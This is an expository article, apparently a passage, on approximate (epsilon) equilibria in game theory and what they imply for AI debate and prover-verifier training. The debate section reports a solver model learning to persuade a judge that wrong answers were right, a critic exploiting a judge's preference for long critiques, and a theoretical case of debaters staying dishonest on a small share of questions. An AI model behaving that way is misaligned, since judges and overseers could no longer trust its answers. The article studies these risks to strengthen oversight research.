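# Approximate equilibria that support behaviour no exact equilibrium supports, and what they imply for honest debate

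## Exact equilibrium, approximate equilibrium and the question for AI debate

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, or exact equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, a player may be able to gain by changing strategy alone, but never by more than a small amount ε (epsilon).

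In many games, loosening the equilibrium condition slightly changes behaviour only slightly. In others, players who are all very close to their best option can behave in ways that no exact equilibrium allows. The standard example is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. This matters for AI safety because some proposals for training honest AI systems rest on an argument about exact equilibrium. They set the rewards so that honest play is the equilibrium, then train the systems towards it, but training only brings the systems close to it.

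### The definitions

Halpern and Pass's *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) defines a game as a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy picks among several with fixed probabilities and is evaluated by its average payoff. In a game with several moves, a strategy must specify what the player does in every situation where they might have to act.

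A best reply to the other players' strategies is a strategy that earns at least as much against them as any alternative. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. For the approximate version, write s for the whole set of strategies, s₋ᵢ for everyone's strategy except player i's, and uᵢ for player i's average payoff. By the definition that Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, use, s is an ε-equilibrium if

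uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε, for every player i and every strategy tᵢ that i could use instead.

A Nash equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium with ε set to zero, so every exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium for any positive ε. The interesting cases are the ε-equilibria that are not exact. Because ε is in the same units as the payoffs, whether it counts as small depends on the stakes.

The extra cases matter for more than one reason. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) treats ε as a measure of how far players fall short of optimising. Mailath and colleagues worry instead that an analyst who has written down the payoffs slightly wrong will overlook an equilibrium of the real game. They prove that a profile of pure strategies is an ε-equilibrium exactly when it is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ by at most ε/2. So a learner that stops ε short of its best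 reply and a reward signal that is off by ε/2 can lead to the same behaviour. This equivalence fails for mixed strategies. A player can put probability ε on an action that is a full point worse than the best one and lose only ε on average, though no small change in payoffs would make that action worth taking.

### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised this game in 1994. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical suitcases, and each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. The airline pays both the lower claim, then moves $2 from the higher claimant to the lower. If they claim $60 and $80, they receive $62 and $58 respectively. If the claims are equal, each traveller receives that amount.

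If both travellers claim 100, both get 100. But a traveller who expects the other to claim 100 does better by claiming 99, which pays 101. The other traveller can see this too, and the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down.

The only pair of claims in equilibrium is (2, 2). At any pair of unequal claims, the higher claimant would gain 2 by matching the lower claim. At any pair of equal claims above 2, each traveller would gain 1 by claiming a dollar less. At (2, 2) nobody can go lower, and a traveller who goes higher gets nothing instead of 2. Allowing the travellers to randomise adds no other equilibrium. Suppose the highest claim that either traveller ever makes is h, and h is above 2. If the other traveller sometimes claims h or h − 1, then replacing h with h − 1 does better against those claims and no worse against lower ones. If the other traveller never claims that much, then replacing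 h with the other's highest claim does better. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives a short version of this argument for two players with the same strategy, and Halpern and Pass state the general result that (2, 2) is the only equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are included.

Now let ε be 1. The best deviation from (100, 100) is to 99, which gains exactly 1, so (100, 100) is an ε-equilibrium. So is every other matching pair down to (3, 3), because the gain from undercutting is always 1. A tolerance of one per cent of the payoff at (100, 100) therefore widens the prediction from the bottom of the range to anywhere in it. Mixed strategies allow an even smaller ε. If both travellers toss a fair coin between 99 and 100, each earns 99.25 on average while the best reply earns 100, so an ε of 0.75 is enough.

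The larger the bonus, the more tolerance the high claims need. If the airline moves p dollars instead of 2, undercutting by a dollar gains p − 1, which is $49 when p is 50. The exact equilibrium is (2, 2) for every p above 1, but people's claims vary with p. Halpern and Pass cite experiments by Capra and colleagues in which players kept claiming high amounts when p was low, and fell to the bottom of the range within a few rounds when it was high. They also report that Becker, Carter and Naeve asked members of the Game Theory Society for strategies with p at 2. Of the 45 who sent in a pure strategy, 33 claimed 95 or more and only 3 claimed 2. The claim of 97 did best against the field, averaging $85.09, and the claim of 2 did worst, at $3.92. This doesn't prove that game theorists are content with near-optimal play, because someone who correctly guessed that most colleagues would claim high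 amounts had every reason to do the same.

*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) points out that any two neighbouring claims, taken alone, form a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better with the lower claim whatever the other does, yet both prefer the pair of higher claims to the pair of lower ones. Going from 100 down to 2 involves 98 such dilemmas, and in each one a player gains a dollar by undercutting an opponent who makes the higher claim.

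### Two sellers

ε-equilibrium does not always support cooperation where exact equilibrium rules it out step by step, as a second game from Halpern and Pass shows. Two firms sell the same good, which costs them nothing to make. Buyers want 100 units at any price up to $200 and buy from whichever firm is cheaper; if the prices are equal, each firm sells 50. Prices are in whole dollars.

At $200 each, the monopoly price, each firm earns $10,000. A firm that drops to $199 takes the whole market and earns $19,900. From there the prices unravel as the claims did, down to almost nothing. (Halpern and Pass list the exact equilibria as both firms charging 0 or both charging 1. Both charging 2 belongs on the list as well, since going from $2 to $1 doubles the sales and halves the price.)

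The difference is how much a player gives up by not undercutting. At a common price of n dollars, undercutting gains 50n − 100, which for large n is nearly as much as the firm was already earning.

| | Travellers at (100, 100) | Sellers at ($200, $200) |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff | 100 | 10,000 |
| Best deviation | claim 99 | charge $199 |
| Payoff from deviating | 101 | 19,900 |
| Gain, as a share of the payoff | 1% | 99% |
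| Highest matching pair when ε is 1% of the payoff | (100, 100) | ($4, $4) |

Both games unravel to an exact equilibrium at or near the bottom. But a player loses little by forgoing any one step of the unravelling only in the travellers' game, which is why a small ε is enough to support the high claims there.

A small ε rules out two firms that always charge the monopoly price, but mixed strategies can still keep prices well above the exact equilibrium. Baye and Morgan (2004), in *Price Dispersion in the Lab and on the Internet*, showed that a little bounded rationality among sellers is enough to produce a spread of prices above cost. *Verification of Bounded Rationality Models of Price Dispersion* (Bazenkov, Glamozdina and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the formula for the ε-equilibrium. When it is applied to the two sellers, with ε at $100 and prices free to vary continuously, neither ever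 charges less than $20. The average price is about $66, and each firm earns about $1,900, against at most $100 in the exact equilibria of the whole-dollar game. Each firm charges the full $200 a tenth of the time, when a slightly lower price would earn $1,000 more on average. Because it does so only a tenth of the time, the mistake costs it $100 on average, which is within ε. The mathematical result holds, but the formula describes real shops poorly. Bazenkov and colleagues tested it on the prices of 30 household appliances on a Russian online marketplace, and the predicted distribution passed the test at only 0.1% of the moments they examined.

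In some games, near-optimal players must behave almost like optimal ones. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, call a game approximation-stable when every ε-equilibrium lies within a small distance of one exact equilibrium, measured by the share of probability a player would have to move between actions. Matching pennies has this property. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, both must stay within about one percentage point of a fair toss. The traveller's dilemma is as far from stable as a game can be, because going from always claiming 100 to always claiming 2 means moving all of the probability. Even a stable game usually allows some departure from the exact equilibrium. Awasthi and colleagues show that if an equilibrium leaves some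 action unused, a player can take that action with probability ε without anyone having more than ε to gain from a change.

### Debate and prover-verifier training

Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers a human cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Nobody assigns the sides, so both systems may defend the same answer. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested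 a recent version in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%.

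Prover-verifier training also trains the checker. A prover writes solutions, and a verifier, usually a weaker model, estimates the probability that each is correct. Part of the time the prover plays a "sneaky" role and tries to get a wrong answer accepted. The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as proofs in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and executes every check exactly. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) state the aim as two conditions. Completeness means that the verifier fully accepts the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct, and soundness means that the verifier fully rejects any solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. In their variant, the prover rewrites the answers of a separate, fixed model in checkable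 form. They prove that both conditions hold in any Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads, that is, commits to its strategy before the prover replies. The proof applies to exact equilibria, whereas their training procedure, which alternates between the two sides for several rounds, approximates one.

### The question that Irving, Christiano and Amodei left open

Irving and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in section 5.5 of the 2018 debate paper. They granted that no practical system can play optimally, so "what matters is approximately optimal play". They hoped that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, and would sometimes miss an argument without setting out to mislead, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They thought that adding randomness to their complexity-theoretic models would probably make it possible to define and analyse approximately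 optimal play. They also warned that behaviour near equilibrium depends critically on the judge, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with hearing a flaw exposed.

Two other worries are easily confused with this one. The first is whether training finds near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues discuss this separately and describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to one that has gone back to lying. The second is the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win on almost all problems by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists such exploitation as an unsolved problem. But a critic that exploits a judge's weakness may be playing very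 well, because the weakness has changed what optimal play is. The question in section 5.5 remains even when the judge is as good as the theory requires and training has gone well.

Honest debate requires less than approximation stability. The debaters' strategies may be some distance from any particular equilibrium, as long as the debaters don't lie. By definition, a lie can persist in an ε-equilibrium only if the liar loses no more than ε by telling it and the opponent loses no more than ε by leaving it unchallenged. Suppose that a win is worth 1, and that on one question in a hundred the judge will accept a false answer unless the opponent objects. An opponent that never learns to object on those questions loses at most 0.01 per debate, averaged over all questions. If play is otherwise optimal, an ε of 0.01 therefore allows a pair of debaters who are honest on 99 questions in a hundred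 and reliably dishonest on the other one. How small ε must be to exclude such pairs depends on the protocol and the judge, and is the subject of later theorems about particular debate protocols.

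## Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or to defect. Mailath and colleagues use the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would rather cooperate and get 2 each than defect and get 0.

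Suppose the same two people play this game, called the stage game, T times. Both know T, and each sees what the other did after every round. Each wants the highest possible average payoff per round. Repetition lets the players reward and punish each other, which can make cooperation an exact equilibrium if the game has no fixed end, but not if both know which round is the last.

### Why exact equilibrium rules out cooperation

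Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first. If T = 100, no round follows round 100, so both players defect in it, whatever has happened before. In round 99 both players know this, so they know that nothing they do now will affect round 100, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every round before it. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The repeated dilemma has only one such equilibrium, in which both players defect in every round, whatever has happened before.

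This argument makes the strong assumption that the players would still play optimally in round 61 after sixty rounds of cooperation, a history that optimal play could never have produced. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, so its strategies can include promises that nobody would keep. For example, in a two-round game, both players might plan to defect in the first round and to cooperate in the second only if both cooperated in the first. Neither can meet that condition alone, so neither can gain by changing strategy. But if both had cooperated in the first round, each would want to defect in the second.

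Even so, no Nash equilibrium leads to actual cooperation. If one did with positive probability, there would be a last round in which anyone might cooperate, because the game is finite. A player who might cooperate in that round could instead defect there and in every later round. They would gain 1 whenever they would otherwise have cooperated in that round. They would lose nothing afterwards, because the other player was going to defect in all the later rounds anyway, and a player who defects never gets less than 0. The original strategies were therefore not an equilibrium. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, also note that there can be no last period in which anyone cooperates with positive probability. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proves a more general result. If the stage game has only one equilibrium payoff, and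 it is also the lowest payoff that the other players can force on each player, then repeating the game a fixed number of times adds no new equilibrium payoffs.

The players must also have common knowledge of when the game ends. Neyman, in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of T is enough to make cooperation possible in an exact equilibrium. Milchtaich and Weiss explain that in Neyman's construction, T can be almost certain to equal one particular number, but there must be some chance, however tiny, that the game goes on for an arbitrarily long time.

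### A tolerance of 1/T

Now suppose that T is common knowledge and that each player only needs to be within ε of a best reply. This means that no change of strategy can raise a player's average payoff per round, measured from the start of the game, by more than ε.

Let both players use grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and defecting ever after. They cooperate in all T rounds and each collects 2T points. A player who defects for the first time in round t collects 2 in each of the t − 1 rounds before it, 3 in round t, and at most 0 in each round after it. The gain from deviating is therefore

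(2t + 1) − 2T = 1 − 2(T − t).

The best deviation from full cooperation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 1/T per round averaged over the game. Starting to defect one round earlier loses 1, and starting in the first of 100 rounds loses 197. With T = 100, full cooperation is therefore an ε-equilibrium at ε = 0.01, which is half of one per cent of what each player earns per round by cooperating. Backward induction fails at its first step, because players who ignore gains of 0.01 per round need not defect in round 100, and the rest of the argument depends on their defecting there.

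If the players use pure strategies and ε is below 1/T, both defect in every round. Suppose instead that someone cooperates in at least one round, and look at the last round in which this happens. A player who cooperates there could defect from that round until the end. As before, this gains 1 in that round and loses nothing afterwards, but now with certainty. The total gain is therefore at least 1, or 1/T per round, which is more than ε allows.

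The behaviour that an approximate equilibrium allows therefore changes abruptly as ε grows. In a 100-round game, two players with pure strategies must defect throughout if ε is 0.0099, but can cooperate throughout if it is 0.01. Cooperating in a single round requires as large an ε as cooperating in all hundred, because in both cases a player could gain by defecting instead of making the last cooperative move. Mailath and colleagues show that every game with a finite number of rounds and actions has a threshold for ε below which the only pure strategies within ε of optimal after every history are the exact subgame-perfect equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, this threshold falls as the game gets longer.

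An ε of 1/T permits cooperation but does not favour it. Suppose the row player cooperates in every round, the column player cooperates only in even-numbered rounds, and both defect for good if either deviates from this pattern. Over 100 rounds the row player gets 50 points and the column player 250. Neither can gain more than 1 point in total, or 0.01 per round, by deviating, so this pattern is also an ε-equilibrium at ε = 0.01, as is defecting in every round. Someone who knows only that the players are within 0.01 of their best replies can predict very little about what they will do.

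### What changes when players randomise

The threshold of 1/T depends on the players using pure strategies. If they randomise, each can cooperate in the last round with a probability of at most εT, because defecting whenever they would have cooperated there gains 1 and affects no other round. Nearly all of the cooperation can survive when ε is below 1/T, despite this limit on the last round.

Take T = 100 again, and let each player privately choose a plan at random before the game starts. With probability 1/3 they play grim trigger to the end. With probability 2/3 they play grim trigger through round 98 and then defect in rounds 99 and 100. Both players are then certain to cooperate for the first 98 rounds. Over the last two rounds, a player's options pay as follows:

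| Own plan | Other plays grim trigger to the end (1/3) | Other defects from round 99 (2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger to the end | 4 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Defect from round 99 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect only in round 100 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

Defecting before round 99 does no better. A player who defects in round 98 gets 3 in that round and nothing afterwards, while one who cooperates gets 2 and can expect 1 more. The best reply therefore earns an expected total of 1 over the last two rounds. The random plan earns 8/9, since it earns 2/3 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. The shortfall is 1/9 in total, or 1/900 per round, which is a ninth of the threshold for pure strategies.

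The shortfall is so small because the players' only mistake is to cooperate in round 100, and they can make it only if both have drawn grim trigger, which happens one time in nine. Cooperating until late in the game is worthwhile because the other player may cooperate to the end. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson described a similar mechanism in 1982. As Sorin recounts, they assumed a small probability that one player always copies the other's previous move instead of maximising, and found that in long games this brings payoffs close to those of full cooperation.

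Spreading the defections over more of the final rounds reduces the required ε further. For any whole number m up to T/2, suppose each player plays grim trigger to the end with probability 1/3ᵐ and, for each j from 1 to m, switches to defecting throughout the last 2j rounds with probability 2·3ʲ⁻¹/3ᵐ. Both players then certainly cooperate until the last 2m rounds, and neither could gain more than 1/9ᵐ in total by changing strategy. With m = 5 and T = 100, they certainly cooperate for 90 rounds at an ε of about 0.00000017 per round.

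If the players may randomise, the number of rounds of certain cooperation thus falls gradually as ε shrinks, instead of jumping at 1/T. Making ε nine times smaller removes two of these rounds. In a 100-round game, the players can still cooperate with certainty in the first two rounds when ε is 10⁻⁴⁸. Requiring randomising players to be within 1/T of optimal therefore rules out very little, although the proof for pure strategies makes 1/T look like a practical target.

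### Cooperation in small steps

Randomising helps because it lets players cooperate a little. In many games they can do this without randomising if they choose a price or a level of effort from a continuous range. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for Pennies*, showed that in finitely repeated smooth games a very small ε is enough to support full cooperation until very near the end. Conlon also found that behaviour depends very little on the size of ε, even in the final rounds.

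Suppose, for example, that in each round two players each choose an effort x between 0 and 1, which lowers their own payoff by x² and raises the other player's by 2x. If both choose 1, each gets a payoff of 1 per round. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Suppose also that the players ignore total gains of up to 0.0001 over the whole game, and that if either falls short of the agreed effort, both choose 0 from then on.

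In the last round, each player can put in an effort of 0.01, because its cost of 0.0001 is within the tolerated gain. That effort is worth 0.02 to the other player. A player who shirks one round earlier saves the cost of that round's effort but loses what the other player would have given in the next round. Shirking earlier is therefore no better than waiting if the square of the earlier round's effort is at most twice the next round's effort. Working backwards from 0.01, the players can put in about 0.14 in the second-last round, 0.53 in the round before that, and the full 1 in every earlier round. They cooperate fully in all but the last three rounds. If the tolerated gain is ten thousand times smaller, they cooperate fully in all but the last four.

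The first small step barely lowers a player's own payoff because the loss from effort rises with the square of the effort, while the other player's benefit rises in proportion to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss from cooperating with a small probability is also proportional to that probability, so cooperation takes more rounds to build up. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, prove a general result of this kind, which they credit to Chou and Geanakoplos. It covers stage games with a continuous range of actions and an equilibrium that some other outcome would improve on for every player. If players are willing to forgo a fixed positive total gain from deviating, however small, they can sustain cooperation when such a game is long enough.

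### Radner's cartels

The economist Roy Radner introduced ε-equilibrium to this subject to study cartels. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) starts from Cournot's model of an industry, in which a fixed number of firms make the same product, each decides how much to produce, and total output determines the price. *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math* (Vienneau, 2013) summarises the other assumptions. The industry lasts for T periods, and nobody can enforce an agreement. Each firm can base its output in each period on all firms' past output. The tolerance ε applies to each firm's average profit over the T periods. To compare industries of different sizes, Radner let the market grow with the number of firms, so that the price depends on average output per firm.

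By the theorem, if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel lasts for any given length of time. If the number of firms is instead large compared with the lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

It is easy to see why the number of firms matters by working through a case with a straight-line demand curve and no production costs. Suppose that n firms share the monopoly output equally, and that if one of them cheats, all go back for good to the output they would choose in a single period. As in the dilemma, the most profitable time to cheat is the last period. The gain, as a multiple of a firm's profit per period in the cartel, is (n − 1)²/4n. Dividing by T gives the smallest ε that keeps the cartel together until the end:

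| Number of firms | Gain from cheating in the last period, in periods of cartel profit | Smallest ε when T = 100, as a share of cartel profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 24.5 | 24.5% |

When a hundred firms share a market, one firm's output hardly affects the price, so that firm can sell far more than its quota before the price falls much. In this example it would produce about fifty times its quota, so a limit on capacity would reduce the gain. When there are many firms, the gain grows roughly in proportion to their number, so the industry's lifetime has to grow at the same rate to keep ε fixed.

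Vienneau points out that textbook competition relies on approximate optimisation too. Each firm takes the market price as given, but with a finite number of firms its output always moves the price a little, so its choice is only nearly optimal. On this view it would be odd to accept near-optimal behaviour when it leads to competition and dismiss it as irrational when it leads to a cartel.

Sorin gives a version of Radner's result for the prisoner's dilemma. For any positive ε, a long enough game has an ε-equilibrium with an average payoff as close as one likes to the payoff from full cooperation. Sorin's players stop cooperating about 1/ε rounds before the end, because the gain from a deviation is averaged over the remaining rounds.

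### Milder punishments and unequal players

Under grim trigger, if one player defects by mistake in round 10 of 100, both defect for the remaining 90 rounds and each loses 180 points. In *Approximate equilibrium in a finitely repeated "Prisoner's dilemma"*, Pisareva and Parilina (2024) replaced grim trigger with a punishment that lasts for a limited number of rounds, depending on when the defection happens. They proved that an approximate equilibrium also exists in these strategies.

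*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) extends this approach to players who differ in temptation and patience. After a first defection, both players defect for m rounds and then go back to cooperating. After a second defection by either player, both defect until the end. The punishment must be long enough that the defector doesn't profit, but it must end early enough that the betrayed player would rather resume cooperation than defect as soon as the punishment is over.

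Write a for the payoff from mutual cooperation, d for the payoff from mutual defection, and bᵢ for what player i gets by defecting alone. If player i defects in round t and nobody discounts the future, the two conditions are

(bᵢ − a)/(a − d) ≤ m ≤ T − t − 1 − (bⱼ − a)/(a − d),

where j is the player whom i betrayed. With the payoffs at the start of this section, both fractions are 1/2. One round of punishment is therefore enough for any defection up to round 97 of 100. From round 98 on, no punishment meets both conditions, and the players simply defect until the end. A mistake in round 10 now costs each player about 2 points instead of 180.

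This leniency requires no more tolerance than grim trigger does. The players must still be willing to ignore a total gain of at least b − a, or 1 with these payoffs, because a player can gain that much by defecting in the last round, when no punishment can follow.

When one player is more tempted to defect than the other, the more tempted player determines how large ε has to be. If only one player's payoff for defecting alone rises from 3 to 4.5, the threshold rises from 1/T to 2.5/T. Deterring that player also takes two rounds of punishment instead of one.

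In games with no fixed end, patience usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. When the last round is known, patience still makes players easier to deter, but it also raises the value, measured from the start of the game, of defecting in that round. In one of Parilina and colleagues' examples, the game lasts 20 rounds, mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 3, and defecting alone pays 15. One player values a payoff one round later at 0.9 of its present worth, and the other at 0.45. One round of punishment is enough to deter the patient player, while the impatient one needs three. But measured from the start of the game, the patient player's gain from defecting in the last round is worth 0.675, while the impatient player's is worth almost nothing, so the patient player determines ε.

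### When exact equilibrium already allows cooperation

A known last round doesn't always rule out cooperation in exact equilibrium. In the dilemma it does so because there is only one way for the last round to go, which leaves the players with nothing to threaten each other with. Suppose that each player has a third option, sabotage:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −3, −3 |
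| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| Sabotage | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the stage game, but so is mutual sabotage, because a player who alone stops sabotaging falls from −2 to −3. Suppose the players plan to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, and both switch to sabotage for the rest of the game if either departs from this plan. A player who defects in round 99 gains 1 there but gets −2 instead of 0 in round 100. A player who defects earlier loses even more. Both players would be willing to carry out the threat because mutual sabotage is an equilibrium. The plan is therefore an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium with 99 rounds of cooperation.

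Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, a long enough finitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs as close as one likes to any combination that meets two requirements. The combination must be possible in the stage game, and it must give each player at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting. For two players, Milchtaich and Weiss state that it is sufficient for the stage game to have, for each player, two pure equilibria that give that player different payoffs. With three or more players, there is a further condition on the range of possible payoffs.

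Not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, gives an example with three players in which only player 3 has them. The prospect of a better or worse ending can induce player 3 to make an otherwise unattractive move in the rounds just before it. That changes the game for the other two and gives player 2 a second possible payoff. Player 2 can then be influenced in the same way, and player 1 through player 2. Player 2's equilibrium payoff can vary only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and player 1's only if it lasts at least 19. Smith proves that a player whom no such chain reaches gets their single stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. This applies to both players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because neither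 has a second equilibrium payoff to start the chain.

If Nash equilibrium is the only requirement, threats that nobody would carry out can also sustain cooperation. Suppose that sabotage instead costs the saboteur 1 and the victim 4, whatever else happens in the round. Defecting is then always the best move in a single round, and the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect throughout. But it is a Nash equilibrium to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, with both players threatening sabotage if anyone defects early. Sorin reports the theorem that Benoit and Krishna published about such cases in 1987. It requires only that each player has a stage-game equilibrium that pays more than the worst the others can inflict. (Smith remarks that the condition for subgame-perfect equilibria is necessary for Nash equilibria too, but this example shows that it isn't.)

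Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper connects these results with Radner's. It treats a repeated game as a long run of rounds followed by an end-game, and shows that the players can sustain cooperation if the end-game contains a large enough threat. That threat can come from a second equilibrium or from the players' willingness to forgo small gains. Two players who ignore a total gain of 1 can accept either mutual cooperation or mutual defection in the last round of the ordinary dilemma. These outcomes differ by 2 points for each player, which is more than either could gain by defecting in the round before.

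## Four ways to measure a small gain

Whether cooperating in round 100 of the 100-round dilemma counts as approximately optimal depends on how one measures the gain from defecting. Defecting in that round adds 1 point, half the payoff from a round of mutual cooperation. This gain is within an ε of 0.01 only if it is averaged over all 100 rounds. For a player who has reached round 100, the gain is still 1 point.

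### When the gain is counted

Number the periods from 0 to N, which makes N + 1 rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present worth of a point that arrives one period later. A history is a record of all moves so far. For a history h that leads up to period t, let Gᵢ(h) be the most that player i could add to their own payoff from period t onward by changing strategy there, while the others' strategies stay the same. Gᵢ(h) is valued in period t. Three versions of ε-equilibrium put different limits on it:

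- Ex ante: δᵗ · Gᵢ(h) ≤ ε. The gain counts at its value before play begins.
- Contemporaneous: Gᵢ(h) ≤ ε. The gain counts at its value when the player deviates.
- Averaged over the remaining rounds: Gᵢ(h)/(N − t + 1) ≤ ε. Here nobody discounts, and the gain counts per round still to be played.

Each condition must hold after every history, including those the players never reach. Game theorists mark this requirement with the word "perfect", as in "ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium". Mailath and colleagues say that Radner used the first and third versions and that they proposed the second themselves.

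Their first example uses the dilemma from the previous section, with both players following grim trigger and δ above 1/2. A player who defects before the last period gains 1 at once and loses at least 2δ afterwards, so defecting can help only in period N. Defecting then gains 1, which is worth δᴺ at the start of the game. Grim trigger is therefore an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium once δᴺ is below ε. If δ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, N must be at least 459, because 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is 0.01002 and 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is 0.00992. In a game one period shorter, players with pure strategies must defect throughout, because whoever cooperates last loses more than ε by doing so. A shorter game is enough for less patient players, and if δ is 0.9, N need only be 44.

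The gain from defecting in the last period, N, is 1 when measured contemporaneously, however long the game is. If ε is below 1, players with pure strategies must therefore defect in period N after every history. Their actions in period N−1 then can't affect what happens in period N, so defecting in period N−1 also gains 1, and by backward induction they defect in every period.

The average over the remaining rounds falls between these two. Suppose the players plan to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. The best deviation is to defect in the last cooperative round, which gains 1. With an ε of 0.01, the plan is an approximate equilibrium only if at least 100 rounds remain at that point, counting the current one. In a 460-round game, they can therefore cooperate in the first 361 rounds. In the 100-round game, they can cooperate only in round 1, even though the same ε equals 1/T,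 which is just enough for full cooperation when the gain is averaged over the whole game.

| Measure, in a game of 460 rounds | Gain from defecting in the last round | Most rounds of mutual cooperation at ε = 0.01, pure strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, discounted at 0.99 per round | 0.0099 | 460 |
| Ex ante, averaged over all 460 rounds | 0.0022 | 460 |
| Averaged over the remaining rounds | 1 | 361 |
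| Contemporaneous | 1 | 0 |

Parilina and colleagues compare the ex ante and contemporaneous measures for their milder punishments. If b is the payoff from defecting alone, a the payoff from mutual cooperation, δ the discount factor and T the number of rounds, then ε must be at least δᵀ⁻¹(b − a) under the ex ante measure and b − a under the contemporaneous one. In their 20-round example with one patient and one impatient player, the threshold rises from 0.675 under the ex ante measure to 5 under the contemporaneous one, half the payoff from a round of mutual cooperation. The patient player determines the ex ante threshold, but the contemporaneous threshold is the same for both players because each gains 5 by defecting in the last round.

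The two measures coincide if players add up their payoffs without discounting. They also coincide for pure strategies in a finite game once ε is small enough. Mailath and colleagues construct a game with no last period in which the measures differ at every ε, however small. A surplus is worth δ⁻ᵗ in period t, so it grows just fast enough to offset the discounting. In each period, two players each choose to take or pass, and the game ends the first time either takes. A player who takes alone gets half the surplus, and the other gets nothing. If both take at once, each gets half the surplus minus 1/2.

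Suppose both players plan to take in period t. Valued at the start, this gives each of them ½(1 − δᵗ), while taking alone one period earlier would give ½. The ex ante gain from taking early is therefore δᵗ/2, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The contemporaneous gain, valued in the period when the player would take early, is always δ/2. With δ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, both players can wait until period 390 under the ex ante measure and collect about 0.49 each. Under the contemporaneous measure, somebody must take in the first period for any ε below 0.495, and the two players then get at most 0.5 between them.

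### Bad actions taken with small probability

Timing is not the only way to make a large mistake look small. A player can also make it rarely. Mailath and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player moves once:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

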